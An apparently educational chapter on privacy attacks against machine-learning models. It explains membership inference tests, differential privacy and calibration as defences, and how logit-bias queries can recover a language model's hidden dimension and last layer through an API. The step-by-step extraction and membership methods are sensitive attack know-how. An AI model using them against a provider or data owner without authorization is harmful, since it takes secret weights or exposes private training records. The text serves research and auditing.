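An attacker can use a model's probabilities for membership inference, which means deciding from the model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. Researchers call records in the training data "members" and all others "non-members". Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record is a member learns that person's diagnosis. Authors and publishers can use the same tests to look for signs that a company trained on their work.

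### Why training leaves a trace

Log loss averaged over many texts is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but the loss on a single text is lowest when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1. A training step on a text therefore raises the probability of its tokens, even those that nobody could have predicted.

Suppose a clinic's appointment letters name each of the five weekdays equally often. A model that gives each day a probability of 0.2 in new letters is calibrated on them. But if the training data contained a letter offering Ms Novak a Thursday, the model might give "Thursday" a probability of 0.6 when given the start of that letter. An ECE computed on new letters would not reveal this. An ECE computed on the training letters would even make the model look underconfident, because the day named in each letter always counts as the right answer.

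Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore compare a model's confidence on a training record with the true frequency:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_0] - p_0^*}{p_0^*}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[p_0]$ is the average probability that models trained on the record assign to its label, and $p_0^*$ is how often that label is right for such an input. If the average for Ms Novak's letter is 0.6, $\Delta$ is 2. A model can be calibrated on new data and still have a large $\Delta$ on its training data.

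Training data is easiest to detect when a model fits it much better than new data. In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 12,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified 100% of those pictures correctly but only 69% of new ones.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against neural networks in 2017. They trained shadow models to imitate the target model, using their own data so that they knew which records were members of each training set. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members, and applied it to the target's outputs. In 2018, Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed a simpler test, which labels a record as a member if the target's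 loss on it is below a threshold.

A single threshold for all records works badly because some records are easier to predict than others. A common proverb has a low loss in almost any language model, and a list of random serial numbers may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) proposes adjusting the score for how hard the record is to predict, and reports far fewer false positives without reducing accuracy. This "difficulty calibration" is unrelated to whether probabilities match observed frequencies.

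The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, makes this correction separately for each record. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe how it works in Meta's software for privacy tests. The attacker trains a set of shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. For each model, the attacker takes the probability $p$ of the record's true label and converts it to

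$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This conversion spreads out probabilities that bunch up near 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. The converted values roughly follow a normal distribution, so the attacker can fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. The attacker then compares the heights of the two curves at the target model's value of $\phi$.

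Suppose the curves have means of 4 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target gives a value of 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97. The ratio of the heights is

$$\frac{\exp\left(-(3.5-4)^2/2\right)}{\exp\left(-(3.5-2)^2/2\right)} = e^{1} \approx 2.7.$$

The observation is 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. How confident the attacker should now be depends on what they believed before. An attacker who thought membership was as likely as not should now put its probability at 73%, while one who started at 1% should go up to only 2.7%.

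The attack takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train many models. A version that needs less compute trains only models without the record and measures how unusual the target's value would be for a non-member. Melis and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 with seven shadow models. The full attack had an AUROC of 0.61, and the reduced version had 0.53.

### Counting false accusations

A membership test is of little use if it labels too many non-members as members. *Stolen Memories* (2019) makes this point about a naive attack that guesses "member" whenever a classifier classifies a record correctly. Against the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this attack would identify every member, but it would also mislabel 69% of non-members. A positive result would be almost no evidence of membership, since classifiers are supposed to be right about new pictures too.

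Attacks with the same AUROC can differ in what matters most, which is how many members they identify while making few false accusations. An attack that identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has an AUROC of only 0.55. Another attack could have the same AUROC because it scores members very slightly higher than non-members on average. If the second attack's scores for both groups follow normal curves of the same width, and the attacker accepts one false accusation per 1,000 non-members, it catches about 0.2% of members, compared with 10% for the first.

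Researchers therefore report the share of members that an attack identifies at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1% or 0.1%. If all records were like the one in the example above, with means of 4 and 2, the AUROC would be 0.92. The attack would identify 37% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14% at 0.1%. Low rates matter because members may be rare among the records tested. False positives could then far outnumber correct identifications, as with perplexity filters when attacks are rare.

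The false-positive rate also depends on which non-members researchers include. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested attacks on pictures from datasets the target was not trained on. The attacks labelled more than a third of the pictures from STL-10, a dataset with similar content, as members. Hintersdorf and colleagues also proved that for ReLU networks, scaling up almost any input makes a confidence-based test classify it as a member. This follows from the same property that made the cat-and-dog network nearly certain that a 500 kg horse was a dog.

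### Tests on language models

An attacker gets one probability for each token in a text and can combine them in several ways. The loss attack averages the logprobs of all the tokens. Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2023, averages only the lowest K% of the logprobs. It is based on the idea that a text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and that training on the text would raise them.

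Suppose one text has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two with 0.2, and another has eight with 0.7 and two with 0.05. Their average logprobs are almost the same, −0.876 and −0.884. With K set to 20, Min-K% Prob averages the logprobs of only the two least likely tokens in each text, which gives −1.6 and −3.0. It therefore rates the first text as much more likely to have been in the training data.

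Other tests correct for how hard a text is to predict. One subtracts the loss of a reference model, a second language model that has memorized less. The zlib test, named after a compression program, divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive texts are easy to compress and easy to predict.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks barely did better than guessing in most settings, despite promising early results. They tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of texts. They give two reasons for the failure. The models had seen a huge amount of data only a few times, so each text left little trace. Texts outside the training data can also be hard to distinguish from those in it, since a new article may repeat phrases from many old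 ones.

Duan and colleagues also explained why earlier attacks had seemed to work. The members and non-members came from different periods, so a test could separate them by date without detecting any memory of the training data. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are passages from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and the non-members come from articles written after 2023. A model released in early 2023 would assign a lower probability to news from 2024 than to an article from 2016, even if neither was in its training data.

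*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) introduces a harder benchmark built from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The table gives the AUROC of four tests on Llama 65B, the largest of the original Llama models.

| Test | WikiMIA | WikiMIA-24 (non-members from after March 2024) | Two versions of the same summaries |
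|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Loss minus reference model's loss | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| zlib | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The model and the cut-off date for members are the same in the first two columns, so the higher scores in the second can't come from stronger memorization. Three of the tests probably improved because the non-members are more recent. In the last column, all four tests score close to random guessing. But this benchmark may be too hard, because the new version of a summary often repeats sentences from the old one, which the model may have seen.

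The same problem affects some of the highest scores in recent work. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.996 on a version of WikiMIA with Llama 2 13B. The attack requires access to the model's internals because it trains a classifier on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token influences the processing of others. Such a classifier could learn to detect a text's date as easily as its presence in the training data.

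### How well a strong attack can do

The attacks that Duan and colleagues tested may have failed only because they were weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by running LiRA at a scale few attackers could match. They trained more than 4,000 language models on random halves of collections of web text, so members and non-members did not differ in date or subject. They used 128 reference models for each attack, and doubling that number barely improved the results.

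For the main test, they trained models in a typical way, showing each text once and using about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The attack did better than chance at every model size, but its unrounded score stayed below 0.7. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. But when Hayes and colleagues increased only the model's size and kept the amount of training data fixed, the attack identified more of the training texts.

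Texts are easier to identify as training data when the model has trained on them more than once. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on a full dataset gave an AUROC of 0.62, while one of the same size trained twice on half of the data gave 0.74. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. Longer texts were also easier to identify, as were texts that came late in training, probably because the model had less time to forget them.

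These results estimate the best that weaker attacks could achieve under the same conditions. They may not apply to current commercial models, which have far more than a billion parameters and may be trained on some documents many times. The results for individual texts were also unstable. Retraining the target model on the same data in a different order could change whether the attack classified a given text as training data.

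### Whole collections and fine-tuned models

A membership test that fails on a paragraph may work on a book. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests do work on large language models if they combine evidence from many documents. Averaging makes a weak signal clearer, as it does with the small differences spread over a long reasoning trace, but the gain is smaller for paragraphs of one book because they aren't independent.

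Fine-tuned models are also easier to attack, because developers usually train them for several passes over a small dataset. An attacker can use the original model as a reference, since it differs from the fine-tuned one only by the training that the attacker wants to know about. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' losses token by token. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, for three passes over 10,000 educational texts. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 nats per token on those texts and 0.331 on new texts of the same kind.

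Averaging over a text's tokens can easily hide the gap of 0.062. Technical terms that occur throughout the dataset improve greatly in both members and non-members. In a text of 100 tokens, one such term with an improvement of 6.2 nats raises the average by 0.062, as much as membership does. The clearest difference appeared on tokens that fine-tuning had made less likely. These tokens lost less probability in members, perhaps because training on the text itself partly offset the drop.

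Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a vote. Their attack slides a window of a few tokens along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. A 100-token text has 96 five-token windows, and a single extreme token can affect at most five of them, so it can't decide the result by itself. The attack's AUROC averaged 0.84 over 11 datasets, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new attack identified 14.6% of members and the earlier one 5.2%.

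Hallinan and colleagues report even higher scores for Tülu, a family of Llama models fine-tuned on instructions. The plain loss attack had an AUROC of 0.84 on the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.92 on the 65-billion-parameter one. However, the non-members came from instruction datasets that Tülu's developers had considered and rejected, so members and non-members differ in more than whether they were in the training data. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by holding back texts from the same source.

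### Hiding or blurring the probabilities

A provider could weaken the attack by returning less information. Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of output from a ten-class classifier: the full list of probabilities, only the probability of the true label, and a list of the labels whose probability exceeds a threshold. In theory and in simulation, the attacker's advantage over guessing shrank at each step but did not disappear. Adding randomness to the list of labels reduced the advantage further, and enough randomness eliminated it but also removed most of the list's usefulness.

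Returning only a label, without a confidence score, doesn't stop the attacks either. A network's label tends to change less easily when someone alters a training picture than when they alter a new one. An attacker can therefore send many slightly altered copies of a picture, count how often the label stays the same, and use that count in place of the confidence score.

Another possible defense is to flatten the probabilities with a high softmax temperature. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that this lowered the accuracy of membership inference on image classifiers. But raising the temperature doesn't remove information from a list of exact probabilities. An attacker who knows that the temperature is 2 and sees two probabilities in a ratio of 3 to 1 can work out that the original ratio was 9 to 1.

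The results of Hintersdorf and colleagues fit this argument. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognize dog breeds, a higher temperature lowered the AUROC of an attack using only the highest probability from 0.78 to 0.70, but raised that of an attack using the three highest from 0.78 to 0.80. It also raised the classifier's ECE from 0.25 to 0.51, so the defence gave honest users worse-calibrated probabilities, and an attacker could get around it by using three probabilities instead of one.

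An attacker can test a language model without its probabilities by sampling text from it. In the n-gram coverage attack, Hallinan and colleagues give a model the first half of a document and ask for the rest, usually 50 times. They measure how much of the real second half appears in each attempt. For example, if the real ending has 200 words and 30 of them are in long runs that the model reproduced, the coverage is 15%. The attack can use the highest coverage from any attempt, since even one close match is unlikely to happen by chance.

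The AUROC for Llama 65B on the two versions of Wikipedia summaries was 0.64, better than any of the four tests that use probabilities. On the original WikiMIA it was 0.65, slightly worse than all four. More samples generally improved the results, which makes sense because the share of attempts containing a phrase approaches the probability that the API hides. Hiding probabilities therefore forces the attacker to make more queries, as it did with adversarial images.

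The same attack let Hallinan and colleagues test commercial models that return only text. On the two versions of summaries, its AUROC was 0.55 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for three GPT-3.5 models. Hallinan and colleagues interpret this as newer models protecting their training data better. On WikiMIA-24, however, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and at most 0.68 for the GPT-3.5 models. The dates of the texts may explain some of these scores, so neither comparison is strong evidence about privacy.

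### Differential privacy

Restricting the output leaves the trace inside the model. Differential privacy limits the trace itself by adding noise during training. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

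The results here are whole trained models, so the guarantee covers anything an attacker could do with the model, including reading its weights. It also limits every membership test. If TPR is the share of members that a test catches and FPR the share of non-members that it accuses, then

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the limit is 15%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives a value above 100%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ require more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

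Developers can also use the inequality in reverse, to calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from an attack's results. If an attack correctly identifies 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Developers call this figure an empirical epsilon. It can show that a model leaks, but a low value may only mean that the attack was weak.

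### Whether calibration reduces leakage

Since the attacks exploit high confidence on training records, better calibration might defend against them. Zhu and colleagues derived an upper limit on the attacker's advantage that rises with $\Delta$, and their simulations showed the same trend. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the classifier's average confidence was more than 25 percentage points higher on training records than on new ones. The paper proposes a defence that forces the model to make less confident predictions.

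Hintersdorf and colleagues found the opposite with label smoothing, a common calibration method. It trains a classifier to give the right class a little less than 100% and to spread the rest over the other classes. The table compares label smoothing on the dog-breed classifier with the Laplace approximation, which treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. The AUROC is for the attack that uses only the highest probability.

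| Method | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | ECE | AUROC of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing | 100% | 65% | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Laplace approximation | 98% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| L2 regularization | 74% | 48% | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Label smoothing made the classifier much better calibrated, but it also made it easier for an attacker to tell which pictures were in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that an overconfident classifier gives probabilities near 1 to many new pictures as well, so the training pictures are hard to pick out. Lowering the confidence on new pictures makes them easier to distinguish from training pictures. The Laplace approximation improved calibration by about as much and did not affect the attack's success.

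These findings are consistent with the theory, because the ECE in the table measures calibration on new pictures, while $\Delta$ measures overconfidence on a training record. An attacker needs the classifier's outputs to differ between training records and new ones. Calibration on new data doesn't measure that difference, and it can improve while the difference grows. L2 regularization reduced leakage because it stopped the classifier from fitting its training pictures so closely, but it also made the classifier much less accurate. This evidence all comes from classifiers, so the effect in language models is less certain. The results of Hayes and colleagues suggest that language models leak little if they are trained on each text only once.

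### The risk that a model reproduces its training text

Membership inference shows that a model has seen a text, but not that it will repeat it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 actually were. They then computed the probability that the model, given a text's first 50 tokens, would write the next 50 exactly. For the training text it was most likely to reproduce, someone would have to try about 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens.

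Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) explain in *Beyond Indistinguishability* why a text can be at high risk of membership inference but low risk of reproduction, or the reverse. Membership inference depends on how much training on the text has raised its probability, while reproduction depends on how high the probability is now. If training raises the probability of a private email from one in a trillion to one in a billion, an attacker may detect the thousandfold increase, but the model will almost never output the email. A famous passage may have a probability of 30% even if the book was not in the training data, because many other pages quote it.

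For the same reason, differential privacy doesn't prevent reproduction. It limits the effect of adding one record, and a model that would have written the famous passage without that record satisfies the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that neither protection implies the other. They also found that in a fine-tuned GPT-2, uncorrected scores such as the loss tracked the risk of reproduction more closely than scores corrected for difficulty. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks go together.

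One proposal measures the risk directly, by the number of queries an attacker would need. An API is $(l,b)$-inextractable if reproducing any protected passage of $l$ tokens takes at least $2^b$ attempts on average. If a passage has probability $p$, the expected number of attempts is $1/p$, so $b = -\log_2 p$. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated against real-world outcomes, because the API samples its text from them.

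The difficulty is that users can often change the probabilities through the API's settings. Besides the temperature, many APIs have a top-k setting, which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Neither setting changes the order of the tokens that remain. A token that ranks third can therefore never have a probability above 1/3, which it approaches when $k$ is 3 and the temperature is very high. If $r_t$ is the rank of the passage's token at position $t$, the probability of reproducing the passage in one attempt is at most

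$$\prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}.$$

Suppose that in a passage of 50 tokens, 45 are the model's first choice, each with probability 0.9, and five are its second choice, each with probability 0.3. A common test checks whether the model reproduces the passage when it always takes the most likely token. The model would fail at the first second-choice token, which would suggest there is no risk. Sampling at temperature 1 would succeed about once in 47,000 attempts. The upper limit from the ranks is 1/32, so $b$ is only 5. A real attacker would not know the right setting for each position, so the true risk is below this limit.

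### Membership tests as audits

Developers are well placed to run these tests on their own models because they know the training data and can hold back a random sample of it to serve as non-members. Melis and colleagues present PrivacyGuard as a tool for such tests and point to Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires assessments of data protection risks. An audit for copyright or leaked personal data should also measure how likely the model is to reproduce text, because a model that passes a membership test may still repeat protected text.

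Outsiders have a much harder task. News publishers, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies over the use of their articles, and membership tests could help support such claims. But to measure how often a test wrongly identifies a text as training data, a publisher needs comparable texts that were certainly not in that data. Articles published after the model's training ended meet this requirement, but they bring back the problem of dates. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that tests based on confidence scores could ever be reliable enough to use as evidence in court.

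Testing a whole archive at once gives a stronger signal, as Puerto and colleagues argue, but it also adds up any bias from badly matched non-members. Long verbatim passages in a model's output are more convincing evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance, but it may have learned them from quotations on other websites. A negative result proves little, because most members in Hayes and colleagues' experiments were hard to tell from texts the model had never seen.

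## Recovering a model's last layer through its API

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret because the weights are expensive to produce and make the model easier to attack. For example, an attacker who has them can compute the gradients that guide a search for adversarial inputs. But every probability an API returns depends on the weights, so an outsider who collects enough probabilities may be able to infer some or all of the weights, which researchers call model extraction. This can recover a small classifier completely. Researchers have also recovered the last layer of large commercial language models and the size of the vectors that enter it.

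### Solving for a classifier's weights

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot x+\beta))}$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $w$ the list of weights and $\beta$ the intercept. Anyone who sees $p$ can reverse the conversion:

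$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that each query gives an attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. There are $d$ weights and one intercept, so $d+1$ queries are enough to recover them if the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose an attacker queries a lender's model that has two inputs, income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With both inputs at 0, the model returns a probability of 0.2689, and $\ln(0.2689/0.7311)$ is −1, so the intercept is −1. With income at 1 and debt at 0, it returns 0.7311, which converts to 1, so the weight on income is 2. With income at 0 and debt at 1, it returns 0.0180, which converts to −4, so the weight on debt is −3, and the attacker has recovered the whole model in three queries.

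The attack would work just as well on a badly calibrated model, because the equations would be the same even if only half of the applicants given 0.7311 repaid their loans. But the attacker needs probabilities with enough digits. If the API rounded its answers to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.02, the same calculation would give an intercept of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and −2.90, which are close but not exact.

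Tramèr and colleagues tested this on six datasets with two classes. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attack took 41 queries on average and never more than 113. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, it would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features in each input, so a model trained on more records doesn't take more queries to copy.

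Networks with several classes and hidden layers give nonlinear equations, but a computer can still solve them approximately. Copying a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records. The researchers also extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's commercial service, including one that took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

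Their attack on decision trees uses even less of the information in the confidence score. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and every input that reaches the same end point gets the same score. The attacker uses the score only to recognize the end point, so any numbers would work as long as each end point had a different one. The attacker then changes one feature of the input at a time to find out which questions lead to that end point.

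When the service returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues could still copy some models with over 99% agreement, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Why a language model's outputs reveal its width

A large language model has far too many parameters for anyone to solve for all of them this way. Its last step is simple, though. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of $m$ numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce the logits:

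$$z = W h$$

The matrix has one row for each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the $m$ numbers in the hidden state. The number $m$, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is usually much smaller than $K$. The original Llama models, for example, have hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

A toy model has three tokens, "yes", "maybe" and "no", and a hidden state of one number. Its last layer has a weight of 2 for "yes", 1 for "maybe" and −3 for "no". The table shows its output for three prompts.

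| Hidden state | Logits (yes, maybe, no) | Probabilities (yes, maybe, no) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, −3 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.592, 0.359, 0.049 |
| −1 | −2, −1, 3 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.976 |

Each set of logits is a multiple of (2, 1, −3), so the logits for all prompts lie on one line in three-dimensional space. The pattern also appears in the probabilities, where the logprob of "yes" minus that of "no" is always five times the logprob of "yes" minus that of "maybe". An outsider who noticed this could conclude that the hidden dimension is 1. "Maybe" can also never be the most likely token, because "yes" is most likely when the hidden state is positive and "no" is most likely when it is negative.

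In a real model, every list of logits is a combination of the $m$ columns of $W$, so the logits for all possible prompts lie in a space of at most $m$ dimensions. An attacker can still detect this after softmax, because each list of logprobs is the list of logits minus a constant, which the attacker can remove by subtracting the list's average.

To find the hidden dimension $m$, the attacker collects complete outputs for many different prompts. Each of the first $m$ outputs points in a new direction, and every later one is a linear combination of them. The rank of the collection, which is the number of independent directions, therefore stops rising at $m$.

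Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the extra outputs are never perfect combinations of the earlier ones. To estimate the model's dimension, attackers compute the collection's singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models whose dimensions were known. The estimate was within 1 of the true value for five of them. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions but seemed to have 757, because eleven varied too little to detect at normal precision.

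Calibration doesn't affect this attack either. Temperature scaling can improve calibration, but it divides all the logits by the same number, so they still span the same number of dimensions.

### The layer up to a change of coordinates

The collected outputs also determine the layer itself, with one ambiguity. In the toy model, weights of (4, 2, −6) and a hidden state of 0.5 would give the same logits as weights of (2, 1, −3) and a hidden state of 1. Nobody can tell these apart from the outputs, because only the product is visible. With more dimensions, the unknown factor becomes an invertible matrix $G$ with $m$ rows and $m$ columns:

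$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h)$$

The attacker recovers $WG$ instead of $W$. $WG$ is like a map of the tokens whose axes have been stretched, tilted and rotated in an unknown way. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, $G$ contains about a million unknown numbers.

Carlini and colleagues proved that no attack through the API can completely remove this ambiguity for standard transformers. An attacker can narrow $G$ down to rotations and reflections, because the normalization step before the last layer forces the hidden states onto a known shape. But the time this takes can grow with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, and the researchers demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

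### Seeing past the most likely tokens

Commercial APIs don't return a logit for every token. At the time of this research, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. It also let users set a logit bias, a number added to the logits of tokens they choose. Developers use this to block unwanted words or restrict a model to certain answers, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

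Suppose an attacker adds a bias $B$ to token $i$ and compares it with a reference token $R$ that has no bias. Write $S$ for the softmax total after the bias. The API returns the logprobs

$$y_i = z_i + B - \ln S \quad\text{and}\quad y_R = z_R - \ln S.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown total and gives the difference between the original logits:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the earlier example of the French capital, Paris, Lyon and Rome have logits of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens, so Rome is hidden. Adding a bias of 5 raises Rome's logit to 6, and the API then returns log probabilities of −0.14 for Rome and −2.14 for Paris. The formula gives −2.14 + 0.14 + 5 = 3, which is the difference between Paris's original logit and Rome's.

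If the API returns five logprobs, one of them serves as the reference, so each query reveals four new logits. Recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker has to repeat this for more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. Finding only the number of hidden dimensions takes fewer queries, because the attacker can use a subset of the vocabulary if it contains more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions.

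An algebraic variant avoids the reference token and should reveal five logits per query instead of four. But Carlini and colleagues found that small errors in the returned numbers grew during the calculation. As a result, the variant needed more queries than the simpler method and recovered the logits to only 11.5 bits of precision instead of 23, where each extra bit halves the possible error.

### Results on OpenAI's models

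Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models in early 2024. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between the recovered weights and the true ones, after the researchers used the true weights to find the best $G$.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
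| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not measured |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not measured |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not measured |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The errors in the recovered weights for ada and babbage were roughly 30 to 40 times smaller than the error of about 0.02 that random weights gave in tests on open models. According to one passage of the paper, the full attack worked on all five models, but the results table gives recovered weights only for ada and babbage. The researchers did not recover the weights of the other three models, to keep them secure. They deleted the data they had collected.

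Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would make the estimate too high. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested a similar number of active parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo. The total number of parameters could be much larger if the model uses only some of them for each token.

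The argument from powers of two is weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, which is a multiple of 512 but not a power of two. Another such multiple, 4,608, falls within the range that Finlayson and colleagues measured. Their raw estimate is therefore better evidence than their guess, although neither has been publicly confirmed.

The API also gave the researchers slightly different numbers when they repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. They could tell which version had answered from the difference between the logprobs of two unbiased tokens, but this used up another of the five logprobs. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that mapping the whole output space would cost $512 if the API always gave the same numbers and $2,724 if it switched at random between four versions.

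### Using the output space as a signature

The space in which a model's outputs lie also identifies the model. In the toy example, the ratio of five between the two differences in logprobs is a signature of the last layer. If the ratio changed to four, a user would know that the provider had changed the layer, even if the answers looked the same.

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether an output can identify the model that produced it, using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many snapshots from training. They took one output from a 70-million-parameter model and measured how closely they could reproduce it by combining other outputs from the same snapshot, from other snapshots, or from other models. No snapshot except the one that had produced the output gave a close match, not even those saved just before and after it. The test needs the probabilities of all tokens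 for one output, but not the prompt.

A customer could use this to tell what a provider has changed. If the probabilities for a fixed prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the space changes too, the provider has updated the last layer. An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, since two different models are unlikely to share a space by accident. But the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch doesn't prove the company is innocent.

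Mapping the space also reduces the number of queries needed for each later output. Once an outsider has $m$ complete outputs, the probabilities of about $m$ tokens in a new output determine the rest. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each complete output then takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000. This helps anyone who needs complete outputs for another purpose, such as recovering a hidden prompt.

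Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits for accountability outweigh the harm to providers, and that providers don't need to change their APIs. Their argument is reasonable for the hidden dimension, because knowing it doesn't let a competitor copy the model. But the API access that reveals it also makes other attacks easier, and a provider can't easily limit that access to auditors when the API is public.

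### Defences and their cost

Providers could remove the logit bias, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without it. But developers also use it legitimately, so Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let developers block words.

Hiding the logprobs but still allowing a logit bias protects much less. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias needed to overtake the top token equals the difference between their logits. For example, Rome overtakes Paris once its bias exceeds 3. The table shows how well Carlini and colleagues recovered logits from three kinds of API that accept a logit bias.

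| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One logprob, with each bias limited to 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
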